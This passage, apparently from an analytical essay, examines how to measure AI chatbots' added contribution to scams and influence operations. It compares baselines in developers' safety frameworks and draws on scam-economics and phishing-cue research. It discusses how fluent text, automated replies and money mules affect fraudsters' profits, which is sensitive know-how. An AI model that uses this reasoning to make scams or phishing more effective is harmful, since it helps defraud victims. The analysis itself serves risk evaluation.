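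The finding concerns hacking rather than fluency. An agent that searches a whole network for a forgotten password can replace days of skilled work, while a chatbot that corrects an email may replace a few minutes of it. A scammer also has to persuade someone, which the hacker doesn't need to do. The NCSC didn't estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The case therefore supports the general principle that speed and cost can matter even when AI offers nothing new, but it doesn't show how much a fraudster gains from better grammar.

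### When writing is a small part of the cost

Cheaper text saves an influence operation little if writing is a small part of its budget. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Suppose an operation spends $1 million, 10% of it on writing, and a language model cuts the cost of writing by 70%. The operation saves $70,000, or 7% of its budget, and would save only 10% if the text were free.

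The calculation is right, but the result depends on the operation. In the romance-baiting division that Gressel and colleagues describe, most of the staff handled the chats. If conversation made up 60% of such a crew's costs and a chatbot halved that expense, total costs would fall by 30%, and the same budget would pay for an operation about 43% larger. The 60% share and the halving are invented, and a share of staff is not the same as a share of costs, but writing is clearly a larger expense here than in a network of fake accounts.

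For influence operations, Musser argues that an existing propaganda outlet has already paid for its accounts, so most of the cost of the next post is writing it. This holds only until a platform removes the accounts and the outlet has to pay for new ones.

Better text might help fake accounts stay online longer. Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often find campaigns because many accounts post identical text, which operators copy to save time. They also describe a news site run by Russian military intelligence, which was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising one another. Later Russian operators hired real freelance writers, some of whom looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model could have supplied original articles without either risk. We don't know how much operators would save this way, since platforms also detect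 fake accounts by their behaviour.

Measuring writing's share of costs in existing operations also leaves out people who never started because writing in their target's language was too expensive or beyond their ability. For them, language may have been the largest obstacle. Once a chatbot removes it, they still need accounts and, in a fraud, a way to collect the money.

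## The case for a fixed baseline and a running total

Most comparisons so far have been with the free software of 2021. An evaluator testing a new chatbot today could instead compare it with the chatbots scammers already use, and would probably find that it adds very little. A third view is that this comparison hides most of the harm. If evaluators measure each model only against those already on the market, every release can look harmless while the total harm keeps growing. Proponents of this view want evaluators to fix the baseline at a date before modern chatbots and keep a running total of the harm added since then.

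Suppose a regulator allows a release only if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Ten models come out one after another, each adding 5%, and all of them pass. The risk is then 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times what it was at the start.

| Release | Added to the existing risk | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 62.9% |

If the regulator had measured against the original baseline, the second model would already have failed. When the baseline moves with each release, developers can also pass easily by splitting a large increase into smaller ones. A model that adds 20% fails, but two successive releases that add 9.5% each both pass, even though together they add almost 20%.

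The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned of this pattern in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), calling it "risk creep". It added that one irresponsible developer could raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

The example assumes that each release makes things worse by the same proportion, which may not be true of help with language. Once a chatbot writes Portuguese as well as a native speaker, the next one can't improve on it much. Most of the gain in fluency over the tools of 2021 may have come in one jump, around 2023. Later evaluations with a moving baseline would leave out a single jump too, because the models that made it would be part of the baseline. Cost and speed have more room to improve, so the ten small steps describe automated conversation better than they describe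 grammar.

### Choosing the year

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named the two kinds of comparison. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, while a *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently state which one they used. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

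Williams and colleagues describe four baselines. Two of them, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model, already include AI and change with every release. The third, the state of the world at an earlier date, is fixed. The fourth, human performance, is fixed only if the people in the comparison don't have current software.

A fixed baseline requires choosing a date, and the choices so far differ. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses 2021 and asks how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to that year's tools. In the same framework, it uses 2024 as the baseline for measuring how much AI helps its own researchers. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as their example of a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, also uses 2023 in its threshold for new kinds of biological and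 chemical weapons, but its footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of that year.

The choice between a 2021 and a 2023 baseline may decide the result when an evaluation measures help with language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could already rewrite awkward English fluently, so a new chatbot gets almost no credit for fluent English when compared with the best models of that year. It gets credit for most of the difference between Grammarly's corrections and a native speaker's prose if the baseline is the tools of 2021.

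OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in 2021, so the tools available that year included language models. OpenAI's "net new" criterion deals with this by excluding frontier AI from the comparison, but OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers only to the tools of 2021. An evaluator who wants a pre-AI baseline for fraud would do better to list the products the hypothetical scammer may use than to name a year.

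### Comparing with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. In a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | What its framework allowed or considered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
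| OpenAI | Could do the same, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security if public models with weaker security were about as capable |
| Microsoft | Counted what a model adds to current tools, including open models |
| Meta | Asked whether a catastrophe would occur without "this particular model" |
| Amazon | Asked what a model adds to existing tools, which might include other models |

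OpenAI sets fairly strict conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that if someone else has already created the danger, its own addition would be small. OpenAI argued that a competitor's unprotected model limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues think companies may also worry about falling behind competitors, since safeguards take money and time, though no company says this in its framework.

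OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a fixed baseline with a moving one. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to help decide whether a model is dangerous, and its clause on competitors affects how strong the safeguards have to be. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in 2025 used a 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards and took competitors into account in setting the safeguards.

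None of these clauses is about translation or grammar, because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks. But a developer could use the same reasoning to relax its checks on scammers. Williams and colleagues set out three steps the developer would have to complete first.

1. Establish that the competitor's model really has the dangerous capability. With biological weapons this is hard, since developers struggle to assess even their own models. With translation it is easy: anyone can give both chatbots the same hundred messages and ask native speakers to rate the results.
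2. Establish that the competitor's safeguards really are weaker. This is hard in either case. If a rival's chatbot willingly polishes a scam email, the rival may still ban the account a day later, and outsiders rarely see that.
3. Establish that relaxing one's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues say the third step depends on three conditions. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

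Learning about other tools and switching between them is less of an obstacle for language tasks than for weapons. Scammers have heard of several chatbots and can move a draft from one to another in seconds. The condition about using tools together is more doubtful, even for language. The romance-baiting workers who pasted machine translations into ChatGPT were already combining two products, but it isn't clear how much they gained, since ChatGPT could also have done the translation.

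A developer might get all three steps right and still help lower standards. If each company may do as little as the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards can lower the standard for the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, most of which use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Williams and colleagues make the same point with aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

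### What the companies changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did less. The new version starts from weaker commitments about future safeguards, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not lower its existing safeguards.

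Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that the commitments had been easy to mistake for something more binding.

Anthropic's decisions therefore depend more openly on its competitors than before, but its reporting has moved towards total risk. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat it covers, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if its own contribution is limited.

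If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must also explain what it knows about those competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

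OpenAI changed less. Its May 2026 governance framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. The clause about matching a competitor is in the Preparedness Framework, not the governance framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing in August 2026 to replace the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model in that framework's highest category for hacking and still referred readers to the April 2025 announcement.

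### Language models inside the older tools

A comparison with "existing tools" for translation and grammar is less neutral than it sounds. The term stopped meaning a dictionary and a spell-checker between 2023 and 2025, when the companies behind the best-known products announced the following changes.

| Year | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grammarly | Added GrammarlyGO, which drafts and rewrites text using OpenAI's models |
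| 2024 | DeepL | Released a paid writing assistant, and then a new translation system, built on its own large language models |
| 2024 | Google Translate | Added 110 languages with the help of PaLM 2, a large language model |
| 2025 | Google Translate | Began using Gemini for idioms and slang |

The change was more gradual than it looks in the table. Google Translate had used neural networks since 2016. In 2020, researchers at Grammarly published a grammar corrector built on BERT and similar models, which are smaller language models that can't hold a conversation. After 2022, the older products gained the ability to rewrite text freely, which had been the chatbots' main advantage over them.

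An evaluator who tested ChatGPT against Grammarly in November 2023, and let the scammer use every feature, would have found little or no uplift in rewriting because GrammarlyGO also ran on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had then removed the ability to polish text from all its models, the scammer would have lost that ability in both products. The evaluator's result would have accurately described the scammer's choices at the time, but it would have been nearly worthless as an estimate of how much OpenAI's models had added to fraud.

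The same drift affects rules that mention existing tools without giving a date. Amazon's standard mentions internet search, but search engines now use language models to answer questions. OpenAI points out that many tools without advanced AI can translate. The popular translation products fit that description in 2015, but fewer of them do now.

The comparison with current tools is still valid. A developer deciding whether to block a translation request needs to know what the scammer would use instead today, which is Google Translate with Gemini in it. But it is a mistake to read "no uplift over existing tools" as "language models have not made fraud worse".

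### When any one of several tools is enough

Suppose three chatbots are on the market, and a scammer needs any one of them to cause 12 units of harm. Removing one chatbot leaves the harm at 12, so each chatbot's marginal contribution is zero, and the three contributions add up to zero. But removing all three would eliminate the harm, so together they account for all 12 units.

Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of redundant causes, or overdetermination. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been fatal, so neither shooter affected whether the victim died. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act changes nothing by itself.

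Parfit excludes bystanders by counting only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the scammer's case, that group is all three chatbots. It does not include a 2021 grammar checker whose output would have fooled nobody.

Williams and colleagues give the legal example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

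The ten releases that each add 5% are a different problem because each makes things a little worse. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* fits them better. In its example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the village goes just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. Treating every 5% increase as acceptable is the same mistake, because the increases add up.

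These arguments are about who does wrong, and the analogy with chatbots is loose. The gunmen and the bandits intend the harm, whereas a company that sells translation mostly serves honest people. An evaluator also needs to measure the amount of harm, and Parfit's principle doesn't provide a way to do that.

One way to get an amount is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the three chatbots to the market one at a time. The first one to arrive adds 12 and the others add nothing. There are six possible orders, and each chatbot comes first in two of them, so its average contribution is

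(2 × 12 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 4

The shares add up to 12, as they should. A post-AI baseline amounts to using only the chatbots' actual release order, so the first chatbot gets all 12 and the later ones get 0. Nobody is likely to evaluate the first one again, since it is already on sale.

The invented scam crew took $4,000 more with a chatbot than with the translation software of 2021. A rival chatbot would have served the crew equally well, so the two chatbots together add $4,000 to the running total.

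| Method | First chatbot | Rival | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each against the 2021 software | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Each against everything else on sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley split | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Evaluators who use a fixed baseline will overcount if they add up the scores of separate models. To get a running total, they have to compare the whole market with the 2021 baseline, then divide the result if they need a figure for each company.

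The equal split gives the same share to a chatbot that every scammer uses and to one that none of them uses, as long as either could do the job. Each share also shrinks as more interchangeable chatbots become available. With a hundred of them, each one's share of the original 12 would be 0.12, which could pass almost any test that a regulator set for single models. The split is useful for dividing responsibility once somebody has measured the total, but it can't replace a limit on the total.

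### Harm that one developer can't prevent

One objection is that a fixed baseline holds a developer responsible for harm it can no longer prevent. Measured against a 2021 baseline, a company that releases a chatbot in 2026 adds $4,000 to the crew's takings, but if it cancelled the release, the crew would just use a rival's chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum similarly objects that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that developers may not be able to keep to them without industry-wide rules.

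The reply is right about what a single company can achieve by holding back a release, but it has little bearing on what the company should measure or publish. A developer can report both that language models as a whole have added $4,000 since 2021 and that its new model adds nothing to what is already on sale. Anthropic's current policy works roughly like this for catastrophic risks. The total matters to people who can act on more than one model at a time, such as legislators, or banks deciding how much to spend on checking payments.

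The third view is harder to apply to language than to weapons. The world would lose some useful biology if every developer made its models refuse to help with pathogens, but removing translation would take away one of the most useful things these models do. Scammers could also still download open models that translate well, so joint action to prevent the full harm is both infeasible and undesirable. More modest joint action is possible, such as every large service closing accounts that behave like scam crews, but Musser's estimates suggest that a good open model limits what this can achieve.

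A fixed baseline also gets harder to use as it ages. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Payment methods, spam filters and the public's wariness have all changed since 2021, so an evaluator can't subtract 2021's losses from this year's and attribute the difference to chatbots. They have to estimate how much fraud there would be today if scammers still had only the software available in 2021, and that estimate involves more guesswork each year.

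## The case that fluent writing seldom limits attackers

On a fourth view, better writing usually doesn't change how much harm attackers do, because they rarely lack good prose. They are more likely to lack workers to talk to victims, bank accounts to receive the money, or an audience. The free tools of 2021 could already make their text good enough. If improving it further adds almost no harm, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because an evaluator will find almost no uplift over either the software of 2021 or a rival chatbot.

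Some versions of this view go further and suggest that polishing a scam email can lose the scammer money. That idea comes from Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher who wanted to know why so many scam emails are so hard to believe.

### Herley's model of viable targets

In the best-known version of the scam, an email offers the reader a share of an African fortune, and the scammer then asks anyone who replies for an upfront payment. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that 51% of the scam emails in one online catalogue named Nigeria as the source of the funds, and another 34% named other West African countries. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. Scammers who invent stolen millions and secret deposit boxes could just as easily claim to be in another country, such as Portugal.

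Herley's explanation is a five-step model that starts from the attacker's labour. Sending the email takes almost no work, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply never pay.

1. Some people are *viable* targets, meaning that they will pay if the scammer works on them. Their share of the population is d.
2. Working on a viable target brings a net gain of G. Working on anyone else wastes effort worth C.
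3. Working on everybody is profitable only if d × G is larger than (1 − d) × C. If 1% of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.
4. The scammer can't see who is viable, but he can see signs of it, so he ranks people and works only on those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches a larger share of the viable people (tp) and also a larger share of the others (fp). In a population of N, his profit is N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C).
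5. He lowers the cut-off until the next group would cost more in wasted effort than it brings in. When viable people are rare he has to stop early, and most of them escape.

In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C, and the scammer can use the available signs to rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. Herley's rates give the following results for a population of 100,000, with profit in multiples of C.

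| Viable share | Viable people he works on | Others he works on | Profit | Profit if he worked on everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,180 of 10,000 | 16,380 of 90,000 | 57,240 | 0 |
| 1% | 340 of 1,000 | 1,287 of 99,000 | 1,773 | −90,000 |

When people who would fall for a scam become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls 24-fold and profit falls about 32-fold. Herley guesses that at most one person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian scam, so its senders have to be extremely selective.

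Scammers can't observe gullibility, so they use the wording of the email to select for it. An outlandish story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, after the scammer had spent hours on them. Herley accepts that a more sensible email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but expects it to lower profit.

Herley writes about the story in the email and doesn't mention grammar. Applying his argument to polishing means assuming that clumsy English mostly puts off people who would never have paid. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) similarly suggest that studies of how convincingly AI models write phishing emails may have tested the wrong skill. They suggest that researchers should perhaps test whether models can write suspicious messages that pick out the best victims.

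### Polishing that loses money

Earlier, polishing doubled the invented crew's replies from 100 to 200 and left the share of payers at 10%, but the crew had the staff for only 50 conversations. Suppose instead that the 100 extra replies come from more sceptical people, only two of whom would pay. Now 12 of 200 would pay, which is 6%. If the crew can't tell them apart and still handles 50 conversations, it takes

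50 × 6% × $2,000 = $6,000

instead of $10,000. The result depends on how many conversations the crew can handle.

| Conversations the crew can handle | Takings with the rough email | Takings with the polished email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| 150 | $20,000 | $18,000 | −$2,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $24,000 | +$4,000 |

Polishing the email raises revenue only if the crew can handle at least 167 conversations. If the crew has staff for all 200, the extra 100 conversations bring in only $4,000, or $40 each. If each conversation costs more than $40 in wages, the crew is better off with the rough email.

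An evaluator shouldn't record an uplift of minus $4,000, though, because a crew that notices the drop can go back to its old email, which brings the uplift closer to zero. The loss also depends on the crew picking its 50 conversations at random, whereas romance-baiting crews screen people first. A crew that could spot every payer at once would take $24,000 with the polished email and $20,000 with the rough one.

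### Evidence for the model

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* criticized Herley for having no figures on how often the emails succeed. It offered a simpler explanation, that scammers copy whatever seems to have worked for others.

The closest thing to a test is Jakobsson and Yen's *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* In that study, 107 people read eight emails, seven of them scams, and picked the main risk in each. They did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On the four targeted scams, such as replies to a Craigslist advert, 42% to 63% gave answers that the researchers classed as naive. So the traditional story puts most readers off. But nobody in the study could lose money, so it can't show whether the few people who believe the story are also the most likely to pay, which the model requires.

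There is better evidence that scammers ration their effort. *Fraudsters target the elderly* (2024), a randomised experiment with 296 fraudsters, found that they engaged significantly more with a would-be victim whose profile described an elderly woman.

Park, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Scambaiter*, advertised goods on Craigslist for slightly more than they cost new on Amazon, so that only scammers would answer. In 97 days they received 13,215 scam emails. Their software replied to 8,048 of these, and scammers wrote back in only 1,626 conversations, about 20%. Scammers who were short of replies would presumably have followed up more of them. But many of the first emails were automated, and some scammers may have dropped out because they noticed the price.

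None of these experiments varied the wording of a first email and tracked whether its readers went on to pay, so the claim that rough English helps a scammer is still a guess. The idea that conversations take a lot of labour is much better supported, since they occupied most of the staff in the division that Gressel and colleagues describe.

### Moving the stolen money

Attackers who persuade more victims still have to collect the money. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that this is the bottleneck in fraud with stolen bank passwords. A thief who has a victim's password can order a transfer, but the bank will reverse it when the victim complains. He therefore needs a *money mule*, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on by a route the bank can't reverse, often believing that this is a real job.

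Suppose the thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires him the remaining $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who is now $8,100 in debt. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, and can't use the mule's account again.

Mules therefore run out quickly. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, cite a Cisco estimate that stolen credentials might exceed mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1. They also note that stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, which would make little sense if emptying an account were easy. If the ratio is anywhere near Cisco's figure, a more fluent phishing email only yields more passwords that nobody can use.

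The same limit could remove the gain from translation in the invented example. If the crew has only five mule accounts, and each can receive only one $2,000 payment, it can collect at most $10,000, however many victims it persuades.

Florêncio and Herley's evidence is old, and their 2011 argument covers only the bank accounts of US consumers. It applies less well to scams in which victims send the money themselves, such as romance baiting or invoice fraud, because these victims are less likely to get it back. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims only 12% of the time in 2023. If banks also reverse fewer of these payments, each mule account should last longer.

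Better writing might ease the shortage of money mules. Thieves recruit mules with offers of work from home, often as a "clearing agent" for a foreign firm, and a chatbot can polish a job offer as easily as a phishing email. If a lack of mules limits how much a thief can collect, each additional recruit raises that amount.

### Getting the message delivered

Email filters also limit attackers, and fluent text may do little to get past them. Jakobsson and Yen sent several hundred old scam emails to accounts they had opened at three providers. Hotmail blocked 66% of the messages and Yahoo 70%.

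Jakobsson and Yen set up each account to reply "Thanks!" to every scam that reached its inbox, but at Gmail this worked for only one of the three accounts. In that account, 90% of the scams reached the inbox, compared with 2% in the other two. The emails came from the same collection, so the difference probably had little to do with their wording. Jakobsson and Yen concluded that Gmail gave a lot of weight to the sender's reputation, which a reply improves. Three accounts provide only weak evidence, and the result also suggests that good writing may help indirectly, because an email that persuades someone to reply may help the next one get through.

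A phishing email usually needs a website to link to. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at counts of phishing attacks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing free web addresses cut phishing that sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers. They add that criminals may have been slow to adopt chatbots. The counts also don't show how many attacks succeeded, so they would not show whether the emails had become more persuasive.

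### Reaching an audience

For influence operations, the equivalent argument is that propagandists can already write more than anyone will read. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued that disinformation was already very cheap to produce, so cost wasn't what limited it. The harder part is getting it in front of people and persuading them. An operation with 500 followers doesn't gain more just by going from ten posts a day to a hundred.

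In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier put more weight on demand. They argued that misinformation was already plentiful and that a small minority of very active users consumed most of it, so extra supply would mostly compete for the same people's attention. They didn't expect better quality to change much either, since propagandists could already make their material look credible.

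The low engagement that OpenAI reported for two recent campaigns fits both arguments. But an operation's text can affect its reach, because people share posts they like and recommendation algorithms promote posts that get reactions. An operator who can easily vary the wording may also keep fake accounts, and their followers, for longer.

The argument is strongest for new fake accounts that nobody follows. A state broadcaster that publishes in a new language may already have the money and name recognition to attract readers, and lack only the text. Someone who emails legislators directly doesn't need followers.

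### When software handles the replies

Herley's model depends on each reply taking a scammer considerable effort to handle. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, accept that the work of persuading people limits scams more than the number of replies does. They conclude that chatbots will make scams much worse, because one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once.

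In Herley's terms, C falls towards zero. Attacking everybody is profitable when d is larger than C / (G + C), so once C is tiny this holds even if very few people are viable, and the scammer no longer needs an email that puts sceptics off.

When the invented crew had staff for 50 conversations, polishing cost it $4,000. If software handles all 200 replies, polishing instead adds $4,000, because the two extra payers are now worth finding. The hundred extra conversations would cost $100 at a dollar each. A dollar is probably a high estimate for a short scam, since the AI models in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) ran a simulated delivery-fee scam at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. An evaluator who tested polishing on a crew that types its own replies would miss this gain.

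But automation doesn't make every reply harmless to the scammer. Satyam and colleagues model defenders who also use software. It poses as a victim until the scammer reveals a mule account, which a bank can then close. A scammer facing these decoys has a reason to screen replies even if software writes all his messages. In the researchers' simulation, the average scam started losing money when between 55% and 60% of its contacts were decoys. They chose most of the costs and payoffs themselves, so the threshold is not a forecast.

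### When one message is enough

The model fits business email compromise badly, no matter how the attacker handles replies. A Nigerian scammer writes to everyone and uses the replies to choose whom to pursue. An attacker who impersonates a supplier has already chosen his target, so an implausible email would put off the only person he needs to convince.

An attacker may not need a long correspondence. Fortune (2023) described how an email that seems to come from a trusted source can get the recipient to pay a fake invoice into the fraudster's account. Suppose an attacker researches 20 companies, and his rough email fools one bookkeeper into paying $10,000. If a polished version fools two into paying that amount, he makes $20,000 without any extra conversations.

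Some of these frauds take longer, and the attacker always needs somewhere to receive the money. But someone who collects two payments a month needs far fewer mule accounts than a gang with thousands of stolen passwords, so the quality of his emails could well be the bottleneck.

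## Do language errors protect the people who receive the messages?

The four views rest on different beliefs about whether language errors protect the people who receive a message, whether fraud and influence operations changed once fluent text became easy to produce, and which comparison an evaluator should make. Experiments can help answer the first question.

### Noticing errors and acting on them

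People often say they look out for bad writing. In *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of how people handle suspicious emails in virtual reality headsets, one participant called typos "a big red flag" and another doubted that hackers "have good grammar".

The features people say they notice in a message can differ from those that change their behaviour. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a study by Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson of nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 staff of a large UK public organisation. Staff said they relied on signs such as whether the sender looked authentic, but authority and urgency influenced whether they clicked. The review also covers an experiment with 7,225 undergraduates, in which a threat about course registration got 37.3% of recipients to click, compared with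 an average of 13.3% across all eight versions of the email. The choice of story can therefore matter a great deal.

In *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015) had five experts rate 25 phishing emails and 25 genuine ones on 13 features. The experts found significantly more spelling and grammar errors in the phishing emails. The researchers then went back to an earlier experiment in which 59 students had sorted the same 50 emails without knowing that the experiment was about phishing. Keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing email counted as correct. The students were right 55% of the time on emails without language errors, but only 43% on emails with them.

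Lower accuracy on emails with errors does not show that errors make people worse at spotting phishing, because the mix of emails could produce the same pattern. If 12 of 16 emails with errors were phishing, against 13 of the other 34, and students kept 70% of all emails regardless of spelling, they would be right about 70% of the genuine emails and 30% of the phishing ones. Their accuracy would then be 40% on emails with errors and 55% on the rest. Parsons and colleagues warn that they did not control which features occurred together. Still, if errors had reliably made students delete an email, accuracy on emails with errors should have been well above 43%, because errors were more common in phishing.

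*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) also suggests that language errors fail to protect many recipients. Its researchers deliberately put spelling errors and other clues into every phishing email they sent to university students, and many students clicked anyway. The researchers speculated that the clues were not decisive for many users. They did not send an error-free version for comparison, so the click rate might have been even higher without the errors.

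*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts* (2022) found that spelling errors make short messages seem less trustworthy, and that trust falls further as errors accumulate. Readers may take an error as a sign that the writer is careless or poorly educated, which would hurt a scammer posing as a bank more than one posing as a hurried colleague. But rating a message's trustworthiness is a different task from deciding whether to open a link on a busy morning, so the finding may not carry over.

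None of these studies sent people the same phishing email with and without errors and counted the clicks, which would be the simplest way to measure how much the errors protect people.

### Counting errors with the NIST Phish Scale

Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails as training need to know how hard each one is to spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a two-part method for rating this difficulty, the Phish Scale, described in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023).

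The first part is a count of cues, which are features that might give the email away or tempt someone to click. The scale lists 23 kinds, including spelling and grammar errors, a generic greeting and a sense of urgency. Each spelling or grammar error counts separately, so three misspellings and two grammar mistakes add five cues.

The second part measures how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The trainer scores four elements from 0 to 8, such as whether the email resembles a normal workplace process, and adds the scores. The trainer then subtracts a score, also from 0 to 8, for how much training or warnings have prepared the recipients for this kind of email. A total of 18 or more is a strong fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. The trainer combines the two parts to rate how hard the email is to spot.

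| Fit with recipients' work | 15 or more cues | 9 to 14 cues | 1 to 8 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Medium | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Weak | Least difficult | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose an email has 12 cues, five of them language errors, and a chatbot removes all five, leaving seven. If the email is a fake invoice sent to people who pay invoices all day, it fits their work closely and was already rated "very difficult". If the fit is only medium, polishing moves the email from "moderately difficult" to "very difficult". On this scale, fixing the grammar often makes less difference to a well-aimed email than to a less well-aimed one.

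An evaluator can't use the scale to estimate how many clicks a misspelling prevents, because it gives every cue the same weight. The scale also counts urgency as a cue that makes an email easier to spot, although the students in Parsons and colleagues' experiment did worst on urgent emails, getting 42% right.

The scale does allow a rough estimate of how much of a typical phishing email's clumsiness comes from language errors. In *Peering into the Phish Bowl*, Neil, Dawkins and colleagues (2023) applied it to 59 real phishing emails that three American colleges had posted online as warnings. Fifty of them (85%) had at least one spelling or grammar error. Such errors made up 204 of the 754 cues, far more than any other kind. The average email had 12.8 cues, and removing every language error would lower that to 9.3, still within the middle band. Polishing wouldn't remove all of these errors,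 because the scale also counts a misspelled web address as a spelling error.

The 85% figure is probably too high for phishing in general. People had spotted and reported every email in the collection, and bad writing may be one reason they did. *F for Fake* (Blythe, Petrie and Clark, 2011) analysed emails from a phishing archive and found that many contained no spelling mistakes. Evidently, many phishers could write or copy clean English more than a decade before ChatGPT.

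### A test with four kinds of email

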